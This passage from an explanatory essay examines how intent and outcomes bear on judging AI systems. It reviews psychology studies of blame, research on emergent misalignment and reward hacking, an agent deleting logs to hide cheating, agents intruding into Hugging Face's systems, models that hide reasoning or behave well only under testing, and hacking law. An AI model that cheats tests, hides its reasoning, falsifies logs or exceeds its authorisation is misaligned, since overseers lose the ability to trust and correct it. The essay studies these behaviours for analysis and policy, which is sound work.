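However, a model's written chain of thought may leave out something that its answer depends on. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Penalising a model for bad reasoning in its chain of thought can also teach it to hide that reasoning while behaving just as badly.

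A model's written output is stronger evidence against it than in its favour. If an agent writes that it lacks permission and then goes ahead, it has at least represented the fact that makes its conduct wrong. If it writes nothing about permission, it may have overlooked the question, or it may have taken the answer into account without writing it down. Even an apparent admission needs support from the model's behaviour, because what a model writes can have little influence on what it does next.

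Reading the model's internal activity directly might avoid these problems. Ashton suggested in 2021 that a court could presumably inspect an algorithm's predictions to check whether the algorithm had foreseen a harm, but also noted that some learning systems never explicitly predict the results of their actions. Another difficulty is that large language models are opaque even to their developers. Gervais and Nay expect this opacity to last, and suggest that courts could draw conclusions against a company that controls a system but cannot explain its behaviour.

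By late 2026, tools for reading a model's internal states were useful but could not prove intent by themselves. Researchers could translate some of a model's internal activity into ordinary text, but the translations were not reliable enough to trust without other evidence, and researchers had no complete account of how a large model works.

An investigator could still use such a tool to decide where to look. If it indicated that the clinic's agent had represented the 40 patients as needing treatment, the investigator would then rerun the agent, once with records showing that the patients had recovered and once with records showing that they were seriously ill. If the agent closed the files only when the patients had recovered, it would be taking their needs into account. If it closed them in both cases, the patients' needs would have made no difference to its choice.

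## Whether people judge machines by intent or by outcome

In a court case about an AI system, jurors with no training in law or machine learning might have to weigh evidence of the system's intent. They might also have to decide what the company behind it knew, or whether the company took reasonable care. A legal standard works as written only if jurors can apply it, and they may resist one they find unjust. Psychologists have tested how ordinary people use intent and outcome to judge both other people and machines.

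### Wrongness, blame and punishment

In *Crime and Punishment*, Cushman (2008) gave online volunteers short stories that varied three facts independently. In one, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class while her partner holds the metal. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she believes the heat will burn it, and whether it does. In the versions without harm, her partner happens to let go. Separate groups of 160 people rated how wrong or how permissible such behaviour was, and how much blame or punishment the person deserved. The table gives the share of the variation in average ratings that each fact explained.

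| Judgement | Belief | Desire | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

People judged how wrong the behaviour was almost entirely by the state of mind behind it, but the outcome considerably affected how much blame and punishment they assigned. The law's heavier sentence for murder than for attempted murder therefore matches a common intuition, even if it is hard to justify. Belief also mattered more than desire, which fits the *Model Penal Code*'s rule that knowingly causing a death is murder even if the killer did not want the person to die.

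In another experiment, Jenny tries to burn her partner's hand, but her partner lets go of the metal Jenny is welding, then picks up a different hot piece and is burned anyway. People blamed Jenny less in this version than when her partner escaped unhurt, although she behaved identically in both. Cushman explains this by proposing that people judge in two separate ways. They start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and they start from an action and examine the mental state behind it. When something else causes the burn, people see that Jenny did not cause it, so they blame her less than they would for her intent alone.

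The stories told people what Jenny believed, but jurors have to infer what a defendant believed, and the outcome may influence what they infer. Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental States*, call this "backwards inference" from outcome to mind. Jurors who know that a chatbot's user died might be more likely to conclude that its developer had understood the danger, even if the developer's test results would have looked ambiguous to someone who did not know about the death.

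### Telling knowledge from recklessness

*Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) tested whether ordinary Americans draw the distinctions that the *Model Penal Code* expects of jurors. The experiments involved 1,326 people and 30 basic stories about a man called John. In one, John drops wooden planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. Each story had five versions, in which he caused the harm purposely, knowingly, recklessly, negligently or without fault.

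Even without legal definitions, participants punished purposeful harm most, negligent harm less and blameless harm least, whether the harm was slight or severe. But they punished knowing and reckless harm about equally. Their ratings for the two differed significantly in only six of the 30 stories, and in one of those six the reckless version received the heavier punishment. Showing participants the Code's definitions did not help them distinguish the two, even when the definitions stayed on the screen.

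In a separate experiment, 201 people tried to match each story to the right definition. They succeeded 88% of the time for blameless conduct and 78% for purposeful conduct, but only 50% for knowing, 48% for negligent and 40% for reckless conduct. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. In the case of a landlord whose tenant dies, a jury that mistakes recklessness for knowledge could raise the maximum sentence from ten years to life.

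The wording may have caused some of the confusion. Some reckless versions said that John did not care about the likely harm, which can sound worse than being practically certain of it. The experiments also tested only whether people could recognise knowledge that a harm would follow, not knowledge of an existing fact, such as whether a rifle fires automatically, which was the issue in *Staples*.

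Later studies are more encouraging. *Modeling Guilty Minds* (2026) asked 212 people to infer a smuggler's state of mind from the circumstances, and found that they treated knowledge as different in kind from recklessness. In ten studies for a doctoral thesis, *Punishing Risk*, Mott found that lay people do vary the blame and punishment they assign with the level of risk. Ginther, Shen and colleagues, in *Decoding Guilty Minds*, found that people eligible for jury service could apply the Code's categories largely as its drafters assumed, with little or no training. But participants tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment where the law usually requires knowledge. Jurors who share that view might convict an AI executive of a knowing offence on evidence that the executive had only ignored a serious risk.

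Jury instructions can also change the verdict. In three of the five studies in *Contrasting Guilty Minds* (Mott and Solomon, 2026), mock jurors were less likely to say that someone had caused harm "knowingly" if they could choose "recklessly" instead. A judge who never mentions recklessness may therefore make jurors more likely to decide, on the same evidence, that the defendant acted knowingly.

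### The same act by a person and by a machine

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) compared reactions to people and machines in dozens of stories. Participants, 5,904 people in the United States, were randomly assigned to read about either a person or a machine doing the same thing. Between 150 and 200 people judged each version.

In one set of stories, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can either save half of them for certain or take a 50% chance of saving everyone. When the gamble failed, participants rated the algorithm's decision more harmful and less moral than the politician's, although they rated the two as equally intentional. When it succeeded, they gave the politician more credit. They judged the safe choice about equally moral whoever made it.

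Participants also judged a driverless car more harshly than a human driver when the vehicle swerved to avoid a falling tree and injured a pedestrian. But they judged humans more harshly than machines for unfair hiring decisions and for using an old national flag to clean a bathroom floor.

To find a general pattern, Hidalgo and colleagues used more than 27,000 individual responses, in which people had rated an act's harm (*H*), intention (*I*) and wrongness (*W*). They put each rating on a scale from 0 to 1 and fitted this equation separately for humans and machines, leaving aside a constant:

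W = b₁H + b₂I + b₃(H × I)

The last term lets harm count for more when the act seems intentional. The three coefficients were 0.182, −0.163 and 0.513 for humans, and 0.345, −0.168 and 0.303 for machines. The table shows what these coefficients imply.

| Change in the act | Added wrongness, human | Added wrongness, machine |
|---|---|---|
| From no harm to the greatest harm, when the act is completely unintentional | 0.18 | 0.35 |
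| From no harm to the greatest harm, when the act is fully intentional | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| From completely unintentional to fully intentional, when the harm is greatest | 0.35 | 0.14 |

Unintended harm added almost twice as much to the perceived wrongness of a machine's act as to a human's. Intent made a very harmful act seem worse in both cases, but much more so for a human.

Hidalgo and colleagues summarise this by saying that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes, but the difference is one of degree. Harm alone explained more than 40% of the variation in judgements of both humans and machines. Intention alone explained no more than 2% for either, and mattered mainly in combination with harm.

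The equation is also weak evidence about causes, because participants rated the harm and intention themselves. Someone who already disliked a machine's decision may have rated it as more harmful for that reason. Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge that treating these ratings as independent inputs is a "heroic assumption", since whether the actor was a person or a machine affected all of them.

### What people think a robot knew

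In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) avoided this problem by directly varying what the agent knew and what happened. Their 513 participants read about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company, or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In some versions a dry season left many people seriously ill, and in others heavy rain diluted the pollution and nobody suffered.

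Stuart and Kneer measured each factor's influence by partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation that the factor explains after excluding what the other factors explain.

| Factor | Effect on wrongness | Effect on blame |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Jarvis knew | 0.189 | 0.219 |
| Whether people fell ill | 0.018 | 0.002 (not significant) |
| Human, company or robot | 0.001 (not significant) | 0.038 |

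Participants therefore judged the robot mainly by what it knew, as they judged the human and the company. They attributed knowledge to all three about equally. They could have chosen more cautious descriptions, such as that the robot "had information" about the pollution, but they preferred these no more for the robot than for the human.

Unexpectedly, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any illness. Stuart and Kneer suggest that serious harm makes people look for a human to hold responsible. They did not test this explanation, because they did not ask participants how much blame the farming company deserved. The effect itself is also uncertain. Only about 43 people read each version, and the difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it did not.

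These results conflict less with those of Hidalgo and colleagues than they seem to. Stuart and Kneer told participants what the robot knew, while Hidalgo and colleagues usually left participants to decide how intentional the machine's act was. People may consider what a machine knew when they are sure of it, and otherwise judge by the harm. An experimenter could test this by reusing the tsunami story and telling only half the participants what the algorithm had predicted.

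The two studies also measured different mental states, since Jarvis could know about the pollution without intending it. A robot with a human name that makes its own decisions may also seem more like a person than "an algorithm" does. In a related experiment, *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart found that people attributed more mental states and more blame to an AI system if they considered it more cognitively sophisticated. A result from one story about fertiliser may not apply to car accidents or hiring.

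### Blame for robots that make hard choices

The psychologist Malle and several colleagues instead studied whether people expect the same choices from robots as from humans. In their story, a runaway train in a coal mine will kill four miners unless a repairman or a repair robot diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Participants tended to blame the human for diverting the train and the robot for *not* diverting it.

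Hidalgo and colleagues see this as another example of judging machines by outcomes. But the human and the robot both understand the consequences and choose deliberately, so the experiment does not compare intentional harm with accidental harm. It suggests that people expect a robot to save the greater number but are less willing for a human to kill one person to do so. Even this finding may not be robust, because when Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, the difference was in the same direction but slight and not statistically significant.

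In Malle's later work, participants blamed a humanoid robot about as much as a human, but blamed less humanlike machines more for failing to save the larger group. According to Stuart and Kneer, roughly 60% to 70% of participants across several of Malle's experiments felt comfortable blaming an artificial agent for breaking a moral rule. At that rate, a jury of twelve would include about four people who were not comfortable blaming a machine.

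### Dividing blame between the system and the company

In some of Hidalgo and colleagues' stories, a company publishes an offensive advertisement designed by either an employee or an AI system. Participants placed more of the responsibility on the company when the AI had designed it. They did the same when an AI system plagiarised song lyrics. When delegated work goes wrong, managers seem able to pass on less of the blame to a machine than to a person.

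Stuart and Kneer cite evidence of an opposite danger, that the more people blame an AI system, the less they blame its owners, users and designers. Both findings could be true, because a company might receive more blame for its AI system's mistake than for an employee's, but still reduce its share by persuading jurors that the system acted independently.

Participants in all these experiments read short descriptions of imaginary machines. Jurors considering an attack like the one on Hugging Face could read an agent's own statement that it lacked permission. Stuart and Kneer's results suggest that jurors would then blame the agent more. The effect on blame for OpenAI is harder to predict, because the transcript might make the company look like a bystander or convince jurors that it should have noticed and intervened.

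### From how people judge to how they should

Shen and colleagues caution that "the descriptive is never by itself prescriptive", and Hidalgo and colleagues say their book is about how people judge machines, not how they ought to. A common way of judging can still be mistaken. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people see a robot pursuing goals and wrongly infer that it has a mind. Their participants may instead have used "knew" loosely, to mean only that the robot had the information and could act on it. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, because people who used all the terms loosely would also have treated them as interchangeable.

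Stuart and Kneer also argue that blame is a social practice, so if many people blame machines, that blame will eventually matter morally and legally, even if it rests on an error. This gives legislators good reason to anticipate such blame, but it doesn't justify adopting it as a standard.

Lay judgements are evidence of how a legal standard will work in practice. If jurors cannot reliably separate knowledge from recklessness, legislators could rewrite the definitions or, as Shen and colleagues suggest, merge the two categories for some crimes. If jurors judge accidental harm more harshly when a machine causes it than when a person does, a fault-based rule could discourage hospitals from using a safer machine. Suppose that doctors miss five tumours in every hundred and an AI tool misses three, but juries find fault in 40% of the doctors' misses and 80% of the tool's. For every hundred tumours,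 the hospital would pay an average of 2 claims if it relied on doctors and 2.4 if it used the tool. If it had to pay for every missed tumour regardless of fault, switching to the tool would reduce claims from five to three.

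## Judging the AI system itself

If a hospital's AI tool misses a patient's tumour, paying the patient's claim settles what the hospital owes, but not whether the developer should retrain, restrict or withdraw the tool. Some of the law's reasons for its standards can guide that choice, while others apply only to an actor that can suffer, pay or change its plans.

### Which reasons apply to a model

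| Reason | Standard it supports | Whether it applies to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment must fit what the offender deserves | Guilty mind | Only if it makes sense to blame a model, which philosophers dispute |
| People need a fair chance to obey | Guilty mind | Only if a model has interests that punishment could harm |
| Fear of accidental guilt stops people doing useful things | Guilty mind | No, though it may apply to the developer |
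| Intent helps to predict later conduct | Guilty mind | Yes, if the model's aims are stable |
| Everyone should meet a reasonable standard of care | Negligence | Yes, as a measure of competence rather than of fault |
| Having to pay makes people careful and limits risky activities | Negligence and strict liability | No, because the developer or deployer pays |
| Harm is easier to prove than fault | Strict liability | Yes |

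Asking what the model was aiming at is more useful for predicting its behaviour, but a judgment based only on what it did is easier to prove.

The standard of proof can also be lower for an AI system than for a criminal defendant. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is a grave wrong. If a developer restricts a harmless model by mistake, users lose a useful tool for a while and the developer loses money. The developer can weigh those losses against the danger the model might pose, but a court may not weigh the conviction of an innocent person in the same way. This reasoning would change if models turned out to have interests of their own.

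### Whether to punish an AI system

Some legal scholars would apply the criminal law to AI systems directly. The best-known is Gabriel Hallevy, whose position Kingston (2018) sets out in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*. Hallevy thinks an AI system can be guilty if it meets every element of an offence. The elements are easiest to meet for strict liability offences, so the program driving a car could be guilty of speeding. Kingston notes that this leaves open who or what the court would punish.

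Abbott and Sarch give the most careful version of the case. They begin with the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend in an online market. The program bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized it and its purchases, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy. The artists knew what sort of market they had chosen, but Abbott and Sarch imagine a similar program that shops for student rooms and learns to buy drugs in a way its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. They call this a "Hard AI Crime", in which a machine has in effect committed a crime and nobody can identify a person who acted with a guilty mind.

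They argue that punishment could deter such crimes and express society's condemnation of them. They offer several answers to the objection that a machine has no guilty mind. A court could attribute a person's state of mind to the machine, as it attributes an employee's to a company. It could also use strict liability offences or develop a test for the machine's own state of mind. Attributing a person's guilt hardly helps with a Hard AI Crime, however, because there is no guilty person.

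Abbott and Sarch in the end reject punishing AI systems because it could confuse people about what these systems are, harm innocent people connected with them, and encourage demands for AI rights. The claimed benefits are also doubtful. Convicting one shopping program would not by itself change how another behaves, so any deterrent would have to work through the people who build and use such programs, and the law can threaten those people directly.

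The sanctions Abbott and Sarch mention for the AI itself include censure, deactivation and reprogramming. A developer can already deactivate or retrain a model without a trial, and a regulator could have the power to order either. A conviction would add only censure, which might make the company seem less to blame.

### The same code with a different apparent purpose

Without punishment, the main reason left to ask about a model's intent is to predict its behavior. Intent helps with this only if two models that do the same thing for different apparent reasons later behave differently. Researchers have tested something close to this by *fine-tuning* models, which means training them further on chosen examples.

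In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers also trained models on the same flawed code but changed the users' messages to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. These models showed almost none of the wider misbehaviour.

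Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with more varied tests in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained between four and ten copies of each model on each kind of data and asked every copy eight questions, 100 times each. The table combines their results with the original figures they cite for GPT-4o trained on insecure code.

| Model and training | Test questions | Misaligned answers |
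|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code that nobody requested | Ordinary | 20% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code that nobody requested | Worded to suggest coding | 65% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Ordinary | Near zero |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Worded like the teaching requests | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code requested for teaching | Worded like the teaching requests | 0.3% |
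| GPT-4.1, secure code | Either | Near zero |

Betley and colleagues suggested an explanation based on intent. An assistant that slips a flaw into somebody's program without saying so probably means harm, while an assistant that writes the same flaw for a teacher is doing what the teacher asked. On this view, the model learned from the training examples what kind of assistant would act that way. Authorisation made a similar difference in *Ruan*, the case about opioid prescriptions.

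The 20% figure probably exaggerates how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers chose those eight questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

### Permission to cheat

Anthropic found a similar effect with *reward hacking*, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines as improving a measured score by exploiting gaps in the measure instead of achieving the intended result. For example, a model might write a program that exits before the tests start, so that no test can fail. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's training that a model could cheat on. They used *reinforcement learning*, which scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour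 more likely. Models that learned to cheat also began to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

The researchers then stated in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The models still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues, who also report that Anthropic has started to use the technique in training Claude. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes instructions of this kind, one of which states that cheating will help researchers find weaknesses in their tests and counts as "helpful, aligned behavior in this case".

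In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the result with a different model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that cheating was the way to pass. They scored each trained model from 0 to 1 on ten measures of misbehaviour, including whether it would frame a colleague or blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system. In five training runs without permission to cheat, the models that learned to cheat had average scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that had permission scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

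Jose and Stastny also tried giving permission in advance. Before the coding tasks, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented articles and other documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. Its answers then favored reward hacking, even when challenged, but after it learned to cheat it misbehaved more widely than the models without permission, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55. A model's stated opinion of an act can therefore be a poor predictor of its behavior after it learns the act.

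### Knowing that an answer is false

Another experiment concerns knowledge rather than purpose. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3.6-27B on false but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The more strongly the model's internal probabilities had favoured the true answer, the more it misbehaved afterwards. After training on mildly wrong mathematics, 4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the most absurd mathematics.

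Absurd answers differ from mild mistakes in other ways too, so the researchers also taught the model single false facts about recent events. They generated one set of training examples from instructions to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false, and another from a detailed description of a world in which it was true. The model repeated the false fact after training on either set, but for 11 of the 12 facts it misbehaved less after training on the second, which usually left it with less internal preference for the truth. The difference resembles that between a liar and someone who is honestly mistaken. Filters for harmful content flagged at most 2.2% of either set, so a developer who inspected only the content would have had little warning.

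### Rival explanations and failed replications

The explanation in terms of intent is incomplete. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) also reduced the effects of insecure code by adding an instruction during training, but their instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". If a good purpose were what kept the misbehaviour from spreading, this instruction should have made it spread more. Tan and colleagues suggest that any instruction that makes the bad behaviour less surprising reduces the pressure to change the model's general character during training. Similarly, playing a murderer because the script requires it is no evidence that an actor is violent at home, however wicked the character is.

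Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, found support for this in four other settings. The instructions that most strongly produced the bad behaviour before training also best prevented the model from learning it. What the model learns therefore seems to depend on whether the act in the training examples is attributed to the instructions or to the model itself. This still concerns *why* the model acted, but it is broader than whether the purpose was good.

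Some results are hard to explain by malice. Tan and colleagues found wider misbehaviour after training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. They explain this by saying that the model somehow "perceives" malicious intent even there, which makes the theory hard to disprove. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing only the format of the training data, from requests for advice to code or the reverse, considerably reduced the effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect highly sensitive to minor features of the data.

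Attempts to repeat the experiments in other models have had mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the insecure-code effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In five of the seven cases where the effect appeared, stopping training early prevented it while the model kept at least 90% of the skill it was learning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) did not find the expected difference between training on insecure code and training on the same code requested for teaching.

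The evidence on permission to cheat is also divided. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated Anthropic's experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models reliably learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent, and permission had no clear benefit. The test of permission used one small model and one training run for each instruction, so it is weaker evidence than Jose and Stastny's repeated runs. It still shows that the benefit of permission is not guaranteed.

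Permission also has drawbacks. Golechha and colleagues found that models learned to cheat fastest when the instructions encouraged it. Dubiński and colleagues found that a training instruction can later trigger misaligned behavior. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions when an instruction asked for them. When the same instruction accompanied unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of them, even though it had been trained on answers it had written itself.

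### What the experiments support

Betley and colleagues used the same insecure code in both experiments, so nobody could have predicted the different results from the code alone. In at least some large models, therefore, the apparent purpose of an act predicts later conduct better than the act does. The predictive argument for considering intent depends on this claim.

The experiments do not fully address the decision a developer usually faces. A court treats a poisoning as evidence of a disposition the poisoner already had, but in these experiments, training on the act helped to create the disposition. If a deployed model deceives a user once, the experiments do not show how likely it is to deceive the next one. They are most directly relevant when a developer trains a model on its own conduct, because rewarding a successful deception may teach the model more than how to deceive in that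 situation.

### Training on outcomes

Developers often ignore purpose when they train a model. Under an *outcome reward*, training checks only the final result, such as whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) explains that this is reliable and takes few resources because nobody has to judge the intermediate steps. One reason for strict liability was likewise that it is easier to prove.

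The resemblance is limited because strict liability puts a price on harm without changing the actor. The farmer who expects to pay for a burnt barn weighs that cost against her profit when deciding whether to burn her field. A model in training makes no such comparison. Each score changes the model itself, so the penalty has to improve how the model makes decisions in general, not just one decision. The model also does not control its activity level, so strict liability loses its main advantage in Shavell's analysis unless the rule also applies to the deployer.

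An outcome reward also measures something different from harm. The owner of the burned barn knows about the loss and has reason to sue, but a program that passes its tests by cheating has no obvious victim, and the training process records a success. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) notes that rewarding only outcomes gives a model no guidance about its reasoning, so it can learn shortcuts. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a comparison in which the model DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in its tasks 0.6% of the time, while a version with further reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time. The paper treats this result as suggestive because it involves one family of models and one set of tests.

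Suppose that honest attempts at a programming task pass the tests 60% of the time and cheating always passes. If a pass scores 1 point and a failure scores 0, honest work averages 0.6 points and cheating averages 1. If inspectors catch a fifth of the cheating and score it at −1, cheating averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points and loses its advantage. But if the model learns to cheat in ways that inspectors catch only a tenth of the time, cheating averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points and regains its advantage. A company can also hide harm from a court, but training tries many variations and reinforces whichever ones escape detection.

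Better measurement would not solve the whole problem. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and two colleagues trained a model only on attempts with correct outcomes, and it still became more likely to cheat later. The written reasoning in the training examples helps explain why. In 32% of the examples, it included a stated intention to pass the tests. Each result was honest, but the model was also learning the reasoning that led to it. A rule based only on outcomes cannot distinguish these examples from ones in which the model was trying to solve the problem.

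### Decisions for each combination of aim and harm

A developer with evidence about both a model's aim and its effects can use the earlier table of aims and harms to choose a response.

| | No harm follows | Harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Good aim** | Keep the model in use, and check whether it was only lucky | Improve its competence or add safeguards, and limit the task until tests show that the change works |
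| **Bad aim** | Treat the act like an attempt: restrict the model and find the cause before anyone is hurt | Isolate or withdraw the model, and test any retrained version in conditions like those in which it misbehaved |

A chatbot that tries to answer truthfully can still make a damaging false claim about a real person. Training it to be more honest would not help, because it was not lying. It may need access to reliable sources, or a safeguard that stops it making unsupported accusations. Crude correction could make the problem worse. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues warn that a model may represent a true correction as false if its earlier training contradicts it. If the chatbot learns to repeat the correction without coming to represent it as true, it may develop the kind of wider misbehaviour that followed training on falsehoods. The researchers' results suggest explaining the new fact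 in a coherent context instead of only instructing the model to assert it.

The agent that deleted log files to hide its cheating did no damage. The law punishes failed attempts at the gravest crimes less severely than completed ones, but a developer has no reason to make that exception. If the purpose of judging an agent is to predict its behavior, one whose deception failed by chance is as worrying as one whose deception succeeded. Harm matters mainly as evidence of what the model can do.

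A stronger response needs more reliable evidence. Suppose agents carry out 10,000 tasks and try to deceive someone in 100 of them. A monitor detects 90 of these attempts, but also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 honest tasks, which is 495. Only 90 of the 585 flagged tasks, or about 15%, involve deception. One flag is a good reason to pause the task for a person to review, but it is weak evidence for withdrawing the model. The case for withdrawal is much stronger if the model keeps trying to deceive people when investigators repeat the situation.

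If a bad aim appears only in a model's written reasoning and never leads to action, treating it as a warning is safer than penalising it in training, because the penalty can teach the model to hide such reasoning.

When a model has both aimed at something bad and done harm, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, isolating it is easier than deciding whether retraining has worked. Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4o models that had learned to misbehave from insecure code, using 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models then behaved almost perfectly on ordinary questions, but still gave misaligned answers about 0.4% of the time when the instructions resembled a coding task. In Anthropic's experiment, safety training removed the misbehaviour from ordinary conversations, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. A developer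 that retrains a hacking agent should therefore test it on hacking tasks rather than in conversation.

When an AI system has a good aim and causes no harm, its developer can easily fail to learn why it got the right result. If a medical chatbot correctly tells ten patients to rest at home, it may have recognised that their symptoms were minor, or it may give everyone the same advice. Testing it with descriptions of a heart attack would show which.

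### When outcomes have to decide

Sometimes nobody can establish what a model was aiming at. A tool that labels scans may have no goal that anyone can usefully describe beyond producing the right label. A hospital that buys a more complex system may have no access to its reasoning. Even when the reasoning is available, it may not match the behaviour. Golechha and colleagues found models that worked on an honest solution in their written reasoning but then submitted one that cheated.

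In these cases the developer or deployer has to judge by results. This works well when outcomes are frequent and visible, and each bad one does limited harm. A hospital that checks 10,000 scans a year can compare the tumours the tool misses with those its doctors miss, and use the tool only for the kinds of scan it reads better than they do. The hospital can do this without knowing why the tool fails, although knowing might help to repair it.

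Judging by results works badly when a single failure could be a disaster. If a model has completed *n* independent tasks without causing a certain kind of harm, the highest plausible rate of that harm, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 harmless tasks. We can wait for a model that sorts invoices to complete that many, but a model that controls part of a power grid might cause a disaster first.

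The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real use and that someone would notice any harm. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test, or that hides its failures, could complete all 300,000 tasks and still be dangerous. A deliberate falsehood in such a model's test logs deserves a response even if nobody has been hurt, because the developer relies on those logs to detect harm.

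## Whose fault counts when an AI system does the harm

A developer can restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, but victims and prosecutors have to pursue the people and companies behind it, and under many laws the outcome depends on what those people intended. A human hacker who did what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026 could expect a criminal charge. Prosecutors can't charge the agents because they are not legal persons, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the intrusion.

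### A law that reaches nobody

Ayres and Balkin write in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that free speech, copyright and criminal law all contain rules that depend on the intention of whoever caused the harm. They add that if AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do, a company might escape those rules by having an AI agent act for it.

Under American law, for example, a trader commits *spoofing* by offering to buy or sell with the intention of cancelling before anyone accepts. Honest traders also cancel orders, so the offence depends on the intention. Suppose a firm tells an AI system to maximise its trading profits, and the system learns to move prices by placing large orders and cancelling them. Nobody at the firm intended to cancel anything. Gervais and Nay discuss a similar trading system and warn that treating the harm as a pure accident could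 weaken deterrence.

The law can assign fault when a person wanted the crime. Someone who orders an AI agent to break into a rival's computers is guilty in the same way as someone who sends a small child to steal. Fault is harder to assign when the instruction was innocent and the system carried it out in a criminal way.

Britain may have the same problem. Its Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990, long before anyone had to consider autonomous agents that could find and exploit security flaws. The law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm.

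### Intent to enter, without intent to damage

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. One of its earliest cases concerned a program that did much more than its author wanted. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to expose weaknesses in network security without slowing anyone's machine.

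The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy, and usually moved on if it did. Administrators could have blocked it by making their computers always report that they had one, so Morris programmed it to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often it would check the same computer. Computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres, and each site spent between $200 and more than $53,000 dealing with the worm.

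In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeal court upheld Robert Morris's conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused damage. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he also intended the damage, but the court held that "intentionally" applied only to the access. An earlier version of the law had required a mental state for both the access and what followed it, and Congress had removed the second requirement. Morris was sentenced to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

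The decision can be reconciled with the presumption of a guilty mind, because someone who deliberately enters other people's computers without permission has already done wrong. A court that ignores whether they wanted the damage therefore does not convict an innocent person. The Act now has three offences, graded by the offender's state of mind about the damage.

| What the offender did | State of mind about the damage | Maximum for a first offence causing at least $5,000 of loss |
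|---|---|---|
| Knowingly sent a program or command | Intentional | Ten years |
| Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | Reckless | Five years |
| Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | None required | One year |

Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to enter a competitor's server and copy a price list, and the agent also wipes the server. Like Morris, the manager intended the access and could be guilty even without expecting the damage.

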